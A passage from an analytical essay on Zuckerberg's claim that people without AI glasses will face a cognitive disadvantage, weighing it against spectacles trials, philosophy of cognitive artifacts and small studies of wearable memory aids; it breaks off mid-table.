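# Will AI smart glasses become necessary for thinking well?

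## The claim and the devices behind it

AI smart glasses have microphones, usually a camera and sometimes a display, which let an AI model respond to the wearer and their surroundings. A wearer can ask them to translate a menu or identify a plant, and their makers also promise help with memory. Meta sells the best-known models, most of them under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Google and Samsung will release a rival on December 10, 2026. Glasses, earbuds and pendants are all kinds of worn AI, meaning an AI assistant that people use through a device they wear.

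In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that people without AI will one day be at a mental disadvantage to people who have it, much as he would be without his contact lenses. He made the remark in passing at the end of a call with financial analysts. It raises the question of whether people will come to need AI smart glasses to think well.

### What Zuckerberg said

On Meta's earnings call of July 30, 2025, Youssef Squali of Truist Securities asked how development of the glasses was going, and whether they would ultimately replace smartphones or whether AI needed some new kind of device. Zuckerberg called glasses the "ideal form factor", or physical shape, for AI because an assistant in them can see and hear what the wearer does all day and talk back (*Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). A display, he said, would add more. He said that without his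 contact lenses he would be at something of a cognitive disadvantage in going about the world, and that in the future a person without AI glasses "or some way to interact with AI" would probably be at "a pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with the people they work with or compete against.

Editors mentioned the glasses in their headlines but left out the alternative. UploadVR's *Zuckerberg: People Without Smart Glasses Will Be At "Cognitive Disadvantage"* (2025) omits it from the title, although the site printed the whole answer underneath. Fortune's headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, *Mark Zuckerberg says anyone not wearing AI glasses...* (2025), also ended by saying they would be at a disadvantage.

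Those few missing words change the claim. Someone with a phone and a chatbot app already has "some way to interact with AI", so on Zuckerberg's wording only people who use no AI at all are at a disadvantage. The sentence can also be read to mean that the glasses themselves must have "some way to interact with AI", which would make the headlines fair. He was talking off the cuff and the grammar doesn't settle which he meant, but his later statements fit the first reading better. On that reading, his next conclusion, that glasses are "a pretty fundamental form factor", doesn't follow, because any phone can satisfy the premise.

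On the same day as the call, Zuckerberg published a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He defined superintelligence on the call as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. The letter argues that it should go to individuals, to direct toward whatever they value, rather than to a central project for automating all valuable work. Each person would have an AI that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals. The letter mentions glasses in one sentence, as an example of the personal devices that it says will become "our primary computing devices" because they see what the wearer sees throughout the day. It describes what people stand to gain and leaves out the warning about falling behind, which he gave only to the analysts.

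Meta's claims for the glasses then grew stronger for a while. It had called them the ideal form factor, but in its recap of Connect, its annual developer conference, Meta (2025) called them "the only form factor" that lets an AI see, hear and talk with its user throughout the day. It also said that they can help improve memory. The word "only" is hard to defend, since a pendant with a camera, microphone and speaker could do much the same.

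In January 2026 Zuckerberg made a new comparison, between AI glasses and smartphones. He told analysts in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that billions of people wear glasses or contact lenses, and that the moment resembled the arrival of smartphones, when it was clearly just a matter of time before flip phones were replaced. He found it hard to imagine that in several years most glasses would not be AI glasses. This is a forecast about what people will buy. People replaced their flip phones for the maps, cameras and games, and because shops eventually sold little else, but the switch doesn't show whether they thought any better afterwards. If the forecast comes true, most frames will contain AI whether or not anyone needs it there. The forecast also leaves out some of the people he counted, because those who wear contact lenses, himself included, have no frames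 to upgrade.

By April 2026, Zuckerberg was describing the glasses as a future "personal agent that's with you all day long" that would help its owner remember things, according to TechPinas' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Views on AI and The Future of Meta* (2026). In an essay that news.baeke.info (2026) summarized from a Guardian report, he shifted the emphasis from the glasses to the AI agent, a program that acts on a person's behalf as well as answering questions. He expected people to reach their agents "through any device, including your glasses".

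By Connect in September 2026, fourteen months after the earnings call, "some way to interact with AI" had gone from a passing qualification to something close to Meta's product strategy. Zuckerberg named Muse, an agent then only weeks old, as the centerpiece of Meta's vision. Users who connect it to their email, bank accounts and other services can have it fill out forms, book tables and pay bills. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "shifted our focus to building the best devices for personal superintelligence". One of those devices, the Muse Charm, is a palm-sized gadget with a screen that gives access to the agent without a phone, computer or glasses. Muse was not yet on the glasses, though Meta was working on it, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026) in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI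 agent*. They also note Zuckerberg's long-held belief that wearable AI will eventually replace the smartphone as people's main way of using technology. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler doubts it. In *The M-pire Strikes Back* (2026), he writes that the glasses are going well but are "one endpoint" among several for reaching the agent, and that they will not push the iPhone into the background any time soon.

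Other makers have made softer claims. When Google showed prototype glasses in May 2025, it too promised a device that takes in what the wearer sees and hears and remembers what matters. Google presented the glasses as useful but did not warn people against going without them.

All of these companies have products to sell, and Meta has invested heavily in its own. Reality Labs, its division for glasses and headsets, lost $4.5 billion on revenue of $370 million in the quarter covered by the July 2025 call, and its losses since 2021 have passed $85 billion. Meta had also just paid €3 billion for a 3% stake in EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and makes the glasses with Meta. Zuckerberg's listeners wanted to know whether Meta would earn this money back. He may still be right, but the claim needs evidence from outside these companies.

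### The argument in four premises

Zuckerberg offered an analogy and left the argument to his listeners. Written out, the case for needing AI smart glasses takes four premises:

1. Benefit: AI improves people's cognitive effectiveness.
2. Worn form: a worn device delivers gains that a phone or computer does not.
3. Competition: people without the device fall behind people who have it.
4. Cost: dependence on the device does not cancel the gain.

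The headline version of the claim requires all of these premises. The qualified version doesn't need Worn form, which makes it easier to defend but much less useful to a company that sells glasses. Zuckerberg never mentioned the Cost premise, but he needs it too, because a tool that helps its owner at first and leaves them worse off later gives no clear advantage.

Benefit depends on what cognitive effectiveness means. Here it means how well a person remembers, reasons, decides and completes mental tasks under stated conditions, with or without tools. The conditions are the most important part of the definition, because a student who gets every sum right with a calculator and half of them right without one has two levels of effectiveness, and neither is the "real" one. To support Benefit, a study therefore has to specify the task and the help people had, and compare people who had the AI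 with similar people who did not (or the same people with and without it). It also has to include cases in which the AI is wrong, because people who copy its answers will copy its mistakes too. The tasks should also resemble things that people actually do. Doing better on a laboratory word list is a gain, but people may not be noticeably worse off without it.

Worn form needs a different comparison, between AI glasses and the same AI on a phone. If a trial finds that people remember more of a conversation with the glasses than with no help, that supports Benefit but doesn't show that the glasses themselves add anything. For that, people would have to remember more with the glasses than with the phone. The extra gain could come from speed, free hands, sensing things that a phone in a pocket misses, or help at moments when the wearer wouldn't have thought to ask. Even then, earbuds or pendants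 might work just as well, in which case the results would support Worn form but not a need for glasses in particular.

Sales are weak evidence for Competition, because many people can buy a device without putting everyone else at a disadvantage. The premise requires a measurable gap between people who have the device and otherwise similar people who don't, in work, study or another setting where people are compared with one another. The gap has to be large enough that going without the device is no longer a sensible choice, because a disadvantage alone doesn't make the device necessary. Part of the gap may also be positional advantage, a benefit that consists in being ahead of others. In that case, people without the device would fall behind, but that advantage would disappear once everyone had it.

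Cost concerns dependence, a state in which losing a tool leaves its user worse off than someone who never had it. Testing for it takes time. Researchers have to follow regular users for months, take the AI away, and measure their unaided performance, which is how well they do with no AI available, against that of people who never used it. Whether any loss they find outweighs the gain depends on how often the user is caught without the device, and a little algebra helps here. Say the device raises performance by an amount *g* while it is working, and long use lowers unaided performance by an amount *l*, which shows only when the device is off. If it works for a fraction *p* of the time, the user comes out ahead on average when

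*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*.

If the device works 90% of the time, the loss when it fails would have to be nine times the gain when it works to cancel that gain out. If it works 50% of the time, an equal loss is enough. The formula treats every hour as equally important, which is unrealistic for work like surgery or flying, but it shows that the answer depends partly on how reliable the hardware is.

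### How the glasses answer a question

When a wearer walks out of a meeting and asks, "What did she say the deadline was?", answering usually takes three computers: one in the frame, one in the wearer's pocket and one in a data center.

The microphones in the frame pick up sound continuously. While the assistant is idle, a small, low-power chip checks that sound for a wake phrase such as "Hey Meta" and discards nearly all of it. On many models, the wearer can also wake the assistant with a touch or a button. Having several microphones makes it easier to separate the wearer's voice from other people's, because a sound reaches each one at a slightly different moment. Once awake, the glasses record the question and send it over a short-range wireless link to the wearer's phone, where an app passes it over the internet to the company's servers. The large AI model runs on those servers because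 it needs far more memory and power than can fit in the arm of a pair of glasses.

On the servers, software converts the speech into text or feeds the sound directly to a model that accepts it, and the model composes an answer. Meta's assistant uses a model called Muse Spark, according to Meta's *Introducing Meta Glasses*. If the question had been about a sign across the street, the glasses would also have sent a photo. The answer comes back by the same route, and the wearer hears it through small open-ear speakers in the arms of the frame, or reads it in the lens if the glasses have a display.

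This works well enough for the capital of Mongolia, but it fails for the deadline because she named the date twenty minutes before the wearer said the wake phrase, when the glasses were storing nothing. For the system to answer, the wearer must have switched on continuous capture beforehand, and software must have transcribed the meeting, identified the speakers and stored the result in a searchable form. When the question arrives, the software has to find the right passage and send it to the model with the question, a step that engineers call retrieval, and the model has to work out who "she" is. Any of these steps can go wrong. If the transcript turns "the fifteenth" into "the fiftieth", nobody will believe it, but "the sixteenth" is a more harmful error because it is a plausible date and the glasses say it in the same confident tone as a correct one.

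A phone could do all of this too, if its owner laid it on the table and pressed record. But the glasses are already in place and pointing where the wearer looks, even at moments when nobody would think, or dare, to take out a phone. So for questions of this kind the case for Worn form rests mostly on capture, and in 2025 the hardware could capture only in short stretches. Meta was talking about "all-day AI" that September, but CGMagazine's *Meta Connect 2025 Showcases Three New AI Glasses Built for Everyday Use* (2025) reported that users could run live AI, Meta's mode for continuous assistance, for only an hour or two. Two hours out of sixteen waking hours makes *p* in the formula above one eighth, so a loss one seventh the size of the gain would cancel it. That estimate is too harsh, because the wearer still has a phone for the other fourteen hours and batteries have improved since, but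 a memory aid still has to be running when the things worth remembering happen.

Proactive assistance is help that the device offers before the wearer asks. For example, when the wearer starts to promise a client delivery on the twentieth, a voice in the ear points out that the deadline is the fifteenth. This would help people who don't know they have forgotten something, which a phone that only responds to questions can't do. It also requires the system to capture information without gaps and judge repeatedly whether what it has is worth an interruption. CGMagazine described Meta's assistant as moving from a tool that people prompt to "an always-available assistant". That is still a step short of proactive, because an assistant can be always available and still offer help only when asked.

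The other big difference between models is the display. Meta's range now runs from audio-only glasses to glasses that also have a camera and a display for text and pictures. The US prices below come from *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a rundown of the conference on vr.org.

| Model | What it can sense | How the answer arrives | US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Sound | Speakers | From $349 |
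| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Sound and images | Speakers | From $449 |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Sound and images | Speakers, or a display in the lens | $799 |

Any of the three could in principle handle the deadline question, since it needs only sound and the answer is one date. A display is worth its price when the answer is long, or when a voice in the ear would get in the way, as it does during a conversation. It adds weight as well as cost. Meta's launch announcement gives 69 grams for the Display model, while the Audio model weighs 43. The Audio model has no camera, so it avoids complaints about wearers filming people without permission, but its assistant cannot see anything. Zuckerberg's argument that glasses are ideal because the AI shares the wearer's view therefore doesn't apply to that model, which is close to a pair of earbuds with lenses.

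### The market in late 2026

Meta will soon have a large competitor in the United States. Samsung and Google have developed glasses that run Google's Gemini assistant. Samsung announced on November 12 that they will go on sale in the United States and South Korea on December 10, the Japanese trade site Keitai Watch (2026) reported in *Samsung to launch Gemini-equipped smart glasses on December 10*. Every model from both partner eyewear brands will be sold in the United States, but only Gentle Monster's will be sold in South Korea. Prices start at $395, according to the Japanese technology blog Sumahon!! (2026) in *Preorders open for Google and Samsung's AI glasses*, which is within the range Meta charges for its models without a display.

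Meta began taking orders for its glasses with a display outside the United States in September 2026, according to *Meta Connect 2026*. Before that, it offered only US buyers the information in the lens that Zuckerberg told analysts would "unlock a lot of value."

It is hard to say how many people own AI smart glasses of any kind, because sellers mostly publish growth rates. According to UploadVR, EssilorLuxottica reported in July 2025 that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses so far that year had more than tripled from a year earlier. In January 2026, Zuckerberg gave the same multiple for sales of Meta's glasses over the whole of 2025. These rates are impressive but not very informative, because a small number is easier to triple than a large one. Meta's accounts don't help much either, because they combine the glasses with virtual-reality headsets. Reality Labs revenue fell 12% in the last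 quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to the timing of headset sales.

Sales figures also don't measure how much people use the glasses to help them think, since a buyer may only play podcasts on them. On the July 2025 call, Zuckerberg said that people like wearing them "just as glasses". He added that the share of owners who used the AI every day was rising, but he did not say what the share was. In April 2026 he reported that the number of people using the glasses daily was tripling year over year. Daily use is a more relevant measure than sales, but it covers any use, so someone who takes a few phone calls through the glasses presumably counts the same as someone who consults the assistant forty times.

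According to Meta, its AI assistant had more than a billion monthly users in July 2025, and more of their queries came through WhatsApp than through any other route. WhatsApp is a messaging app that people run on their phones, so the most common way to use Meta's AI required no glasses.

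## How far the comparison with corrective lenses holds

Zuckerberg compared AI smart glasses to corrective lenses, which have good evidence behind them. Researchers have given spectacles to some people who needed them, made others with the same need wait, and measured how much each group earned, learned or harvested.

### What spectacles do for work and learning

Presbyopia, the loss of near vision that comes with age, becomes noticeable at around 40 and makes it hard to read small print or find the right leaf on a tea bush. In *Effect of providing near glasses on productivity among rural Indian tea workers*, Reddy, Congdon and colleagues (2018) report on PROSPER, a trial with 751 tea pickers on three estates in Assam who had presbyopia and owned no glasses. Optometrists had the workers stand at a bush in their usual picking stance and chose lenses that let them make out the two or three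 leaves and a bud that pickers look for. The glasses cost $10.20 a pair, including delivery. Half the workers, chosen at random, got theirs before an eleven-week stretch of the high season, and the other half got theirs afterwards.

Both groups picked more than before, because yields rise at the peak of the season. Workers with glasses went from 25.0 to 34.8 kilograms a day, and workers without them went from 26.0 to 30.6. Output rose by 39% with glasses and 18% without, and the reported gain of 21.7% comes from the difference between these increases. By the end, workers with glasses were picking about 14% more than those without. Either figure is a large gain for ten-dollar glasses, and the estates tied pay to the weight picked.

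The results by age are more persuasive than the headline figure. Glasses raised the output of workers aged 50 and over by 31.6% of its starting level, twice the percentage gain of workers in their early forties. Among those who got glasses, the older pickers started out 1.7 kilograms a day behind the youngest and almost caught up. The workers knew whether they had glasses, so some may have tried harder, and the field team worked for VisionSpring, which distributes eyewear. But pickers took their glasses off before the weighing, so the staff at the scales didn't know who was in which group, and extra effort doesn't easily explain why the gain grew with age.

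*The effect on income of providing near vision correction to workers* (Sehrin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports on THRIVE, a trial that gave reading glasses to about half of 824 villagers in Bangladesh, among them weavers, grocers, farmers and tailors. At the start, both groups reported a median income of $35.30 a month. Eight months later, the median was $47.10 for people with glasses and still $35.30 for people without, a difference of a third. This is weaker evidence than the tea study because people reported their own incomes, which varied greatly, and the researchers completed the trial's public registration only after enrollment had begun.

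Short-sighted children have the opposite problem, because they can read a book but not the blackboard. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of providing free glasses on children's educational outcomes in China*, found 3,177 children in 252 primary schools who needed glasses. Only 15% of them wore glasses. The researchers randomly assigned each school to one of three groups, in which these children got free glasses in class, a voucher for glasses at a county hospital, or only a prescription and a letter to their parents. At the end of the school year, the children given free glasses scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than the prescription-only group. That would move a child in the middle of the class past about four classmates in a hundred. *The impact of uncorrected myopia on individuals and society* equates the gain to half a semester of learning.

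The effect was about half the size that the researchers had designed the trial to detect, and the margin of error ran almost to zero. One likely reason is that many children left their glasses off. At an unannounced check, 41% of the free-glasses group were wearing them, against 26% of the prescription-only group. Results also varied by classroom. Free glasses raised scores by 0.45 standard deviations where teachers did all their teaching at the blackboard, but made no difference where teachers used it little or not at all. The 0.45 is a rough estimate, because Ma and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the trial and just 156 children were in the all-blackboard classes. Still, you would expect this pattern if the children gained by seeing the board. In *Effect of Eyeglasses on Student Academic Performance*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) found something similar in two Chinese provinces.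 Free glasses raised scores in the poorer province but not in the wealthier one, which the researchers put down mainly to the wealthier province's richer households and lower use of the blackboard.

So the same eyesight can put a child at a disadvantage in one classroom and not in another. New technology can also make poor sight a bigger problem. Bangladesh now pays all its social benefits through mobile phones, and *Prevalence of presbyopia among social safety net beneficiaries* reports that 62.6% of the recipients screened had presbyopia, which probably makes it harder for them to use a phone.

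Researchers could copy the tea trial to test whether people without AI smart glasses are at a disadvantage. They would give the glasses to a random half of a workforce, measure output that somebody pays for, and check whether the gains were largest for the people and tasks the glasses should help most. They would also have to decide whom to enroll, which is harder for AI glasses than for spectacles.

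### Where lenses and AI differ

An eye test can show whether someone needs lenses. Reddy and colleagues, for example, excluded 291 workers from their study because they had normal near vision. There is no similar test for needing AI, since no test of memory or reasoning places healthy adults below the normal range because they lack an AI assistant. Zuckerberg presumably sees worse than most people without his contact lenses, but he thinks as well as he ever did without AI.

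This answer is a little too quick, because nearly everyone develops presbyopia. Being unable to read a menu is normal at 60, yet few people would call reading glasses an enhancement. Someone defending Zuckerberg could likewise argue that forgetting what people said in meetings is a weakness even though everyone does it. But the older tea pickers had once seen the buds clearly, and some of their younger colleagues still did. No one has ever had a searchable transcript of last Tuesday in their head, so an AI that supplies one adds a new ability rather than restoring a lost one, as reading glasses do.

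Corrective lenses also help with perception, whereas AI helps with thinking. In *Varieties of Artifacts*, the philosopher Richard Heersmink (2021) distinguishes perceptual artifacts from cognitive ones. Perceptual artifacts help people perceive or measure the world by correcting the senses, as spectacles and hearing aids do, or by amplifying them, as binoculars do. Cognitive artifacts, such as maps, diaries and search engines, help with mental tasks like remembering or finding the way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar distinction, grouping glasses with hammers and maps with multiplication tables.

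AI glasses could make a judgment for the wearer, whereas corrective lenses only help her see what she is judging. A tea picker with reading glasses can see the bush clearly, but she still has to know which leaves to take, and a novice who doesn't know will pick badly even with perfect eyesight. AI glasses with a suitable display could outline every shoot worth picking. The novice could then keep up with the experts as long as the glasses were working, without learning how to recognize those shoots herself.

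Heersmink accepts that one device can belong to several categories, and gives the example of Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses. He counts it as cognitive because it shows reminders and directions, and as perceptual because it corrects faults in eyesight. But it corrects eyesight only if it has prescription lenses. The lenses and the computer are then two tools in one frame, and needing one is no evidence of needing the other. The billions of people Zuckerberg points to, who wear glasses or contacts, need the lenses.

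The wearer of a badly wrong lens usually notices because everything stays blurred. An AI's mistakes, like the plausible but wrong deadline, are harder to spot, and catching one depends on having another way to check. Someone who asks the glasses to read a street sign can look at the sign, but someone who asks what a colleague said twenty minutes ago can check the answer only against their own memory, and they asked because they didn't trust it. An assistant can also be right nine times and wrong the tenth, whereas a bad lens is wrong in the same way every day, so its owner can take it back to the optician.

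The company behind an AI assistant can also replace the model overnight after the customer has bought the glasses, whereas an optician can't alter lenses once the customer has left the shop. A wearer who tested the assistant carefully in the spring may therefore be relying on a different model by the fall.

Another worry is that the tool weakens its user. Many families in rural China believe that wearing glasses harms children's eyes, and some government websites there have said the same. Ma, Congdon and colleagues (2015), in *Safety of Spectacles for Children's Vision*, used the school trial to check this. After eight months they tested the children's sight without glasses. Sight had declined in both groups, as happens at that age, but children who had been offered free glasses or vouchers could read about a quarter of a line further down the chart than the rest. The difference is tiny,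 and the analysis was exploratory and covered a single school year, but the result goes against the families' fear.

This is the kind of test that the Cost premise requires, and spectacles seem to pass it. In the formula from the previous section, their *l*, the loss in unaided performance, is about zero. That result doesn't automatically carry over to AI, because a short-sighted eye gets no useful practice from straining at a blackboard, while a person trying to remember a name or work out a route does get practice, which an assistant can take away.

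### What users keep when the tool is gone

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, classifies cognitive artifacts by what their users can still do without them. In an essay for Nautilus, he calls the abacus complementary because, with enough practice, a user can picture the beads and move them in her head, doing the sum without the abacus. He calls the calculator competitive because it gives a faster answer but doesn't teach its user how to work it out. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains that abacus users can see the method and learn to copy it, while a calculator keeps its method hidden.

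Krakauer draws the same contrast between maps and satellite navigation. People who use a map for long enough can memorize it, while drivers who follow spoken directions can arrive without knowing how the streets connect.

Krakauer writes that people who lose a competitive artifact are "no better than when we started", though he also fears that such tools will diminish human abilities. Danaher's definition adds that they may be worse. A tool that teaches nothing leaves *l* at zero, and only a tool that erodes an ability creates dependence. Spectacles teach nothing either. Wearing them doesn't train the eyes to focus, and people don't consider this a fault. A serious objection to AI glasses therefore has to show that people who lose them will be worse than before they used them, not just no better. That requires evidence of the kind that researchers have looked for in studies of navigation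 aids and memory.

Danaher also thinks that two categories are too few. He thinks better with a pen and notepad than without, but the notepad doesn't do his thinking for him, and he never expects to outgrow it. He adds that tools change what people have to do. Someone with a to-do list no longer searches their memory, but has to write the list, keep it and look at it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates predicts that writing will make people forgetful, but few readers since have thought that Plato should have avoided writing. Danaher doesn't find this precedent very reassuring about AI, because people moved on to other mental work after writing took over some of the remembering, and a machine that was better at everything might leave them no other mental work to move on to.

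Fasoli (2017), in *Substitutive, Complementary and Constitutive Cognitive Artifacts*, offers a finer classification, based on what happens while the person is using the tool:

- A complementary artifact supports a mental process that the user still carries out. Someone reading a map has to match it to the streets around them and choose a route.
- A substitutive artifact does all or most of the process. Someone following satellite navigation has to enter the destination and know left from right.
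- A constitutive artifact makes possible a task that could not exist without it. Nobody can read without a text.

Fasoli's "complementary" is broader than Krakauer's because it includes tools that teach their users nothing, such as Danaher's notepad. Fasoli also recognizes that people can use a substitutive tool in a complementary way. His example is a traveler who has learned the route from a map and glances at the navigator once or twice to make sure. Similarly, the wearer who wants to know the deadline can ask the glasses for the date, or she can try to remember it, settle on the fifteenth, and then ask whether that is right. Trying first gives her practice at remembering and some chance of noticing when the glasses are wrong.

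Fasoli doubts that many people will bother, because people tend to avoid mental effort when a tool can spare them from it. He imagines navigation devices that sometimes show only a map, without directions, so that their owners keep their sense of direction. The equivalent in AI glasses would be an assistant that asked for the wearer's guess before answering, but Meta seems unlikely to promote such a feature.

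But he doesn't think substitution is always harmful. Phone books replaced the memory for phone numbers, and he sees little to regret in that. Calculators can help people think when the arithmetic is one step in a harder problem. By this standard, AI glasses that record where their owner parked are probably harmless. Glasses that evaluate a colleague's argument for her are more worrying, because she needs to be able to evaluate arguments herself to judge the glasses' answers.

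### Correction, enhancement and Harris's reply

A corrective aid brings an impaired ability closer to the normal range, while an enhancement raises an ability above what is normal for the person or the population. Philosophers usually reserve "enhancement" for biomedical methods such as drugs and surgery, but the distinction applies to devices too. The analogy therefore seems to fail, because Zuckerberg's contact lenses correct his vision, while an AI assistant, if it works, enhances a healthy adult's thinking.

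The strongest reply comes from the bioethicist John Harris, who denies in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that there is a real distinction between therapy and enhancement. Spectacles are one of his examples. They treat short sight, but they also give the wearer a new capability, and Harris defines an enhancement by its effect, whatever the provider intended. He then argues from consistency. People approve of spectacles because seeing better is good for the person who sees. That reason applies equally to someone who starts with normal eyesight and ends up with better. Anyone who accepts spectacles on these grounds must therefore accept enhancement too, unless they have some other objection, such as danger or unfairness. In *A not so new eugenics*, Robert Sparrow summarizes the general argument: people already accept the improvements that other technologies have made to their welfare and abilities,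 and this commits them to human enhancement.

*Embrace the path to perfection*, a review of Harris's book in Times Higher Education, agrees that spectacles both treat and enhance but rejects his conclusion. It argues that the short-sighted person lacked the capability because his sight was defective, and that the idea of a cure makes no sense unless something was wrong. *Human Enhancement* (Moseley and Juengst, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise holds that a technology can have both uses without erasing the logical difference between them. That seems right, but it does little damage to Harris's argument, because a clear distinction can still be a poor guide to what people should be allowed to do. Binoculars, for example, extend eyesight far beyond the normal range, yet birdwatchers aren't expected to justify using them.

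Harris's argument gives a good reason to think that AI glasses are permissible. Zuckerberg's claim needs much more than that, because a permissible tool can still be unnecessary, as binoculars are for most people most of the time.

Harris says in *getting better all the time* that using genetic technology to make people healthier, more intelligent and longer-lived is a moral duty, not just permissible. Even if that duty extended to AI glasses, it would depend on the glasses doing people good, which is the Benefit premise again. It also wouldn't follow that people without the glasses could not think well. If something counts as an enhancement because of its effect, glasses that left their wearers worse off in the long run would not be one.

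A tool can correct a deficit without being necessary. In the Chinese classrooms that barely used the blackboard, glasses corrected the children's sight but did not improve their mathematics. Telescopes enhance normal vision, and many astronomers could not work without them. AI glasses could likewise become indispensable without correcting anything, so Zuckerberg's conclusion may be true even if his analogy fails. To support it, he would need evidence about what people need to do their work and keep up with rivals. His own need for contact lenses doesn't provide that evidence, because it comes from his eyesight.

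### Four hard cases

In one respect, the comparison with lenses is strongest for glasses that describe the scene to a blind wearer, because the wearer has a clear deficit. But the wearer receives a conclusion ("the bus is the number 12") and cannot look at the bus to check. Heersmink describes a different device, which turns images from a camera on the glasses into patterns of vibration on the skin that people can learn, after long training, to recognize as objects. That device is closer to a lens because it changes the input and leaves the interpreting to its user, although AI descriptions are far quicker to learn to use and can handle print. Glasses that make up for missing sight could also take over the work of a blind person's other abilities, which might then be lost. Heersmink notes that blind people build especially good mental maps and can cross complex cities using a cane, their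 hearing and their sense of smell.

Meta's hearing feature is much more like a pair of corrective lenses. Huamani and Ortutay report that Meta announced in September 2026 that its glasses would work as an over-the-counter hearing aid, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, for people who perceive a mild to moderate hearing loss. The feature makes speech easier to hear, but the listener still has to work out what it means. An earlier feature helps wearers follow a conversation in a noisy room, and it can help someone with perfect hearing hear better than normal, so the same glasses can either correct hearing or enhance it. The hearing aid differs from a lens mainly in how people pay for it. Owners of supported glasses can add it for $150 or get it with a Meta subscription, while few opticians charge a monthly fee for lenses. Someone with hearing loss might well come to need these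 glasses, but they would need them as a hearing aid and could switch the assistant off.

Glasses that recognize a face and quietly say the person's name are a corrective aid for someone with dementia, even though they supply the answer outright. Losing the skill through lack of practice matters less here, because the illness is already taking it away. But mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed, because a person who no longer recognizes her neighbor can't tell when the glasses misidentify him.

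The same glasses, running the same software, are an enhancement for a salesperson with a good memory. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point with an operation to strengthen the ankle, which treats an injured cyclist but enhances a healthy one who wants to win races. The salesperson also has more to lose than the person with dementia, because she can still learn her customers' names and may stop trying. Part of her gain may also be positional, since customers are pleased that she remembers them because so many other people don't.

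A salesperson of 60 who was good with names at 35 but now struggles to recall them falls between these two people. He isn't ill and his trouble is common at his age, but the same was true of the older tea pickers. A name prompt might work much like reading glasses for him. A trial could test this by giving the prompts to a random half of a sales force of all ages. If the prompts work as a correction, the older staff should gain the most and catch up with their younger colleagues, as the older pickers did. If everyone gains equally, the prompts also help people who have no decline to correct, which reading glasses don't do.

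## What worn AI does for memory and performance

A rough version of the salesman's name prompter already exists. *AR Secretary Agent* (El Haddad, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes glasses that photograph a face when the wearer taps a ring, reduce it to 128 measurements and compare these with those of the faces on file. If one matches closely enough, the lens shows the person's name and a short summary of the last conversation. The researchers tried the system on 12 people from a university campus.

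Many experiments on worn AI test a dozen or two people in a laboratory for about an hour, and the team that built the prototype usually runs the test. Trials of spectacles, by comparison, have had hundreds or thousands of participants. The work on worn AI is also very new. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 papers, 103 of which came out in 2024 or later. Small studies can still show whether a device works at all, and sometimes which part of it helps.

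### From recording to prompt

*Memoro* (Zulfikar, Chan and Maes, 2024) describes a memory aid worn as a headset that plays sound through the bones of the skull, leaving the ears free for conversation. Its microphone listens all the time, and software turns the speech into text. The most recent 75 characters serve as the current context. As older text drops out of that window, a small language model converts each block of it into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The system stores the embedding with the words and the time. Blocks with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "What are his outdoor hobbies?" can find a remark about hiking and jogging even though they share no keywords.

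Suppose the wearer is in a supermarket, has told an attendant that she has eggs and bread, and can't think of the last item on her list. She holds down a button on a ring and asks, "What was the third thing?" That question is too vague to match any particular memory, so the software adds the current context, converts both into numbers and picks out the ten closest memories. It sorts these by time and sends them to a large language model, which replies, "Bananas." In a second mode, she presses the button when she gets stuck mid-sentence, and the model works out what is missing without her asking a question. She still has to press the button, so this isn't proactive assistance.

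Twenty people used Memoro during a live conversation. They also tried a version that ignored the context and gave longer answers, and they tried having no aid. Memoro made them more confident about what they recalled without harming the conversation, and 15 of the 20 preferred it to both alternatives. But confidence is an awkward measure for a memory aid, because a wrong answer spoken clearly can also raise it. Memoro also has no camera, lens or display, so any support it gives the Worn form premise applies to headsets, not smart glasses.

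A proactive aid is harder to design because it must choose when to interrupt. *ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that estimate what is in the wearer's working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Software identifies the objects in view, transcribes nearby speech and treats each of these as an item the wearer probably has in mind. In this model, items fade with time, and new ones push out old ones. A language model drafts messages that might be useful. For each draft, the program estimates its value, based on relevance and importance, and its disruption, based on how much it would displace from working memory or confuse with what is already there. The program sends a message immediately if its value is high and its disruption is low, and delays or discards the rest.

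Pu and colleagues give the example of a man laying the table for guests. He puts a bottle of wine near the edge, and the model drafts a warning. Just then a friend asks how many eggs are left, and he goes to the fridge to count them. The warning would now compete with the counting for his attention, so the program holds it back until he has finished and returned to the table, where the bottle is still near the edge.

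Twelve people laid tables, packed for trips and did similar tasks, sometimes with ProMemAssist and sometimes with an assistant whose timing was set by a language model. ProMemAssist was more selective about when to speak, and people responded to it more warmly. But everyone had one assistant or the other, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done just as well without one. ProMemAssist's estimate of working memory is also a guess, because the camera can show that a fork is on the table but not whether the wearer is thinking about it.

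### What wearers remembered

El Haddad and colleagues measured memory itself. Their 12 participants each listened to four people speak for three minutes. A third didn't know a test was coming, a third knew, and a third could take notes on their phones. Afterward, everyone wrote down what they remembered, read AI summaries made from the glasses' recordings, and added whatever else came back to them. The scores are percentages of the keywords in the talks, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

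| Group | Recalled at first | Added after the AI summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about the test | 27.8 | 20.6 | 48.4 |
| Told to remember | 29.6 | 17.5 | 47.1 |
| Took notes on a phone | 56.8 | 2.3 | 59.1 |

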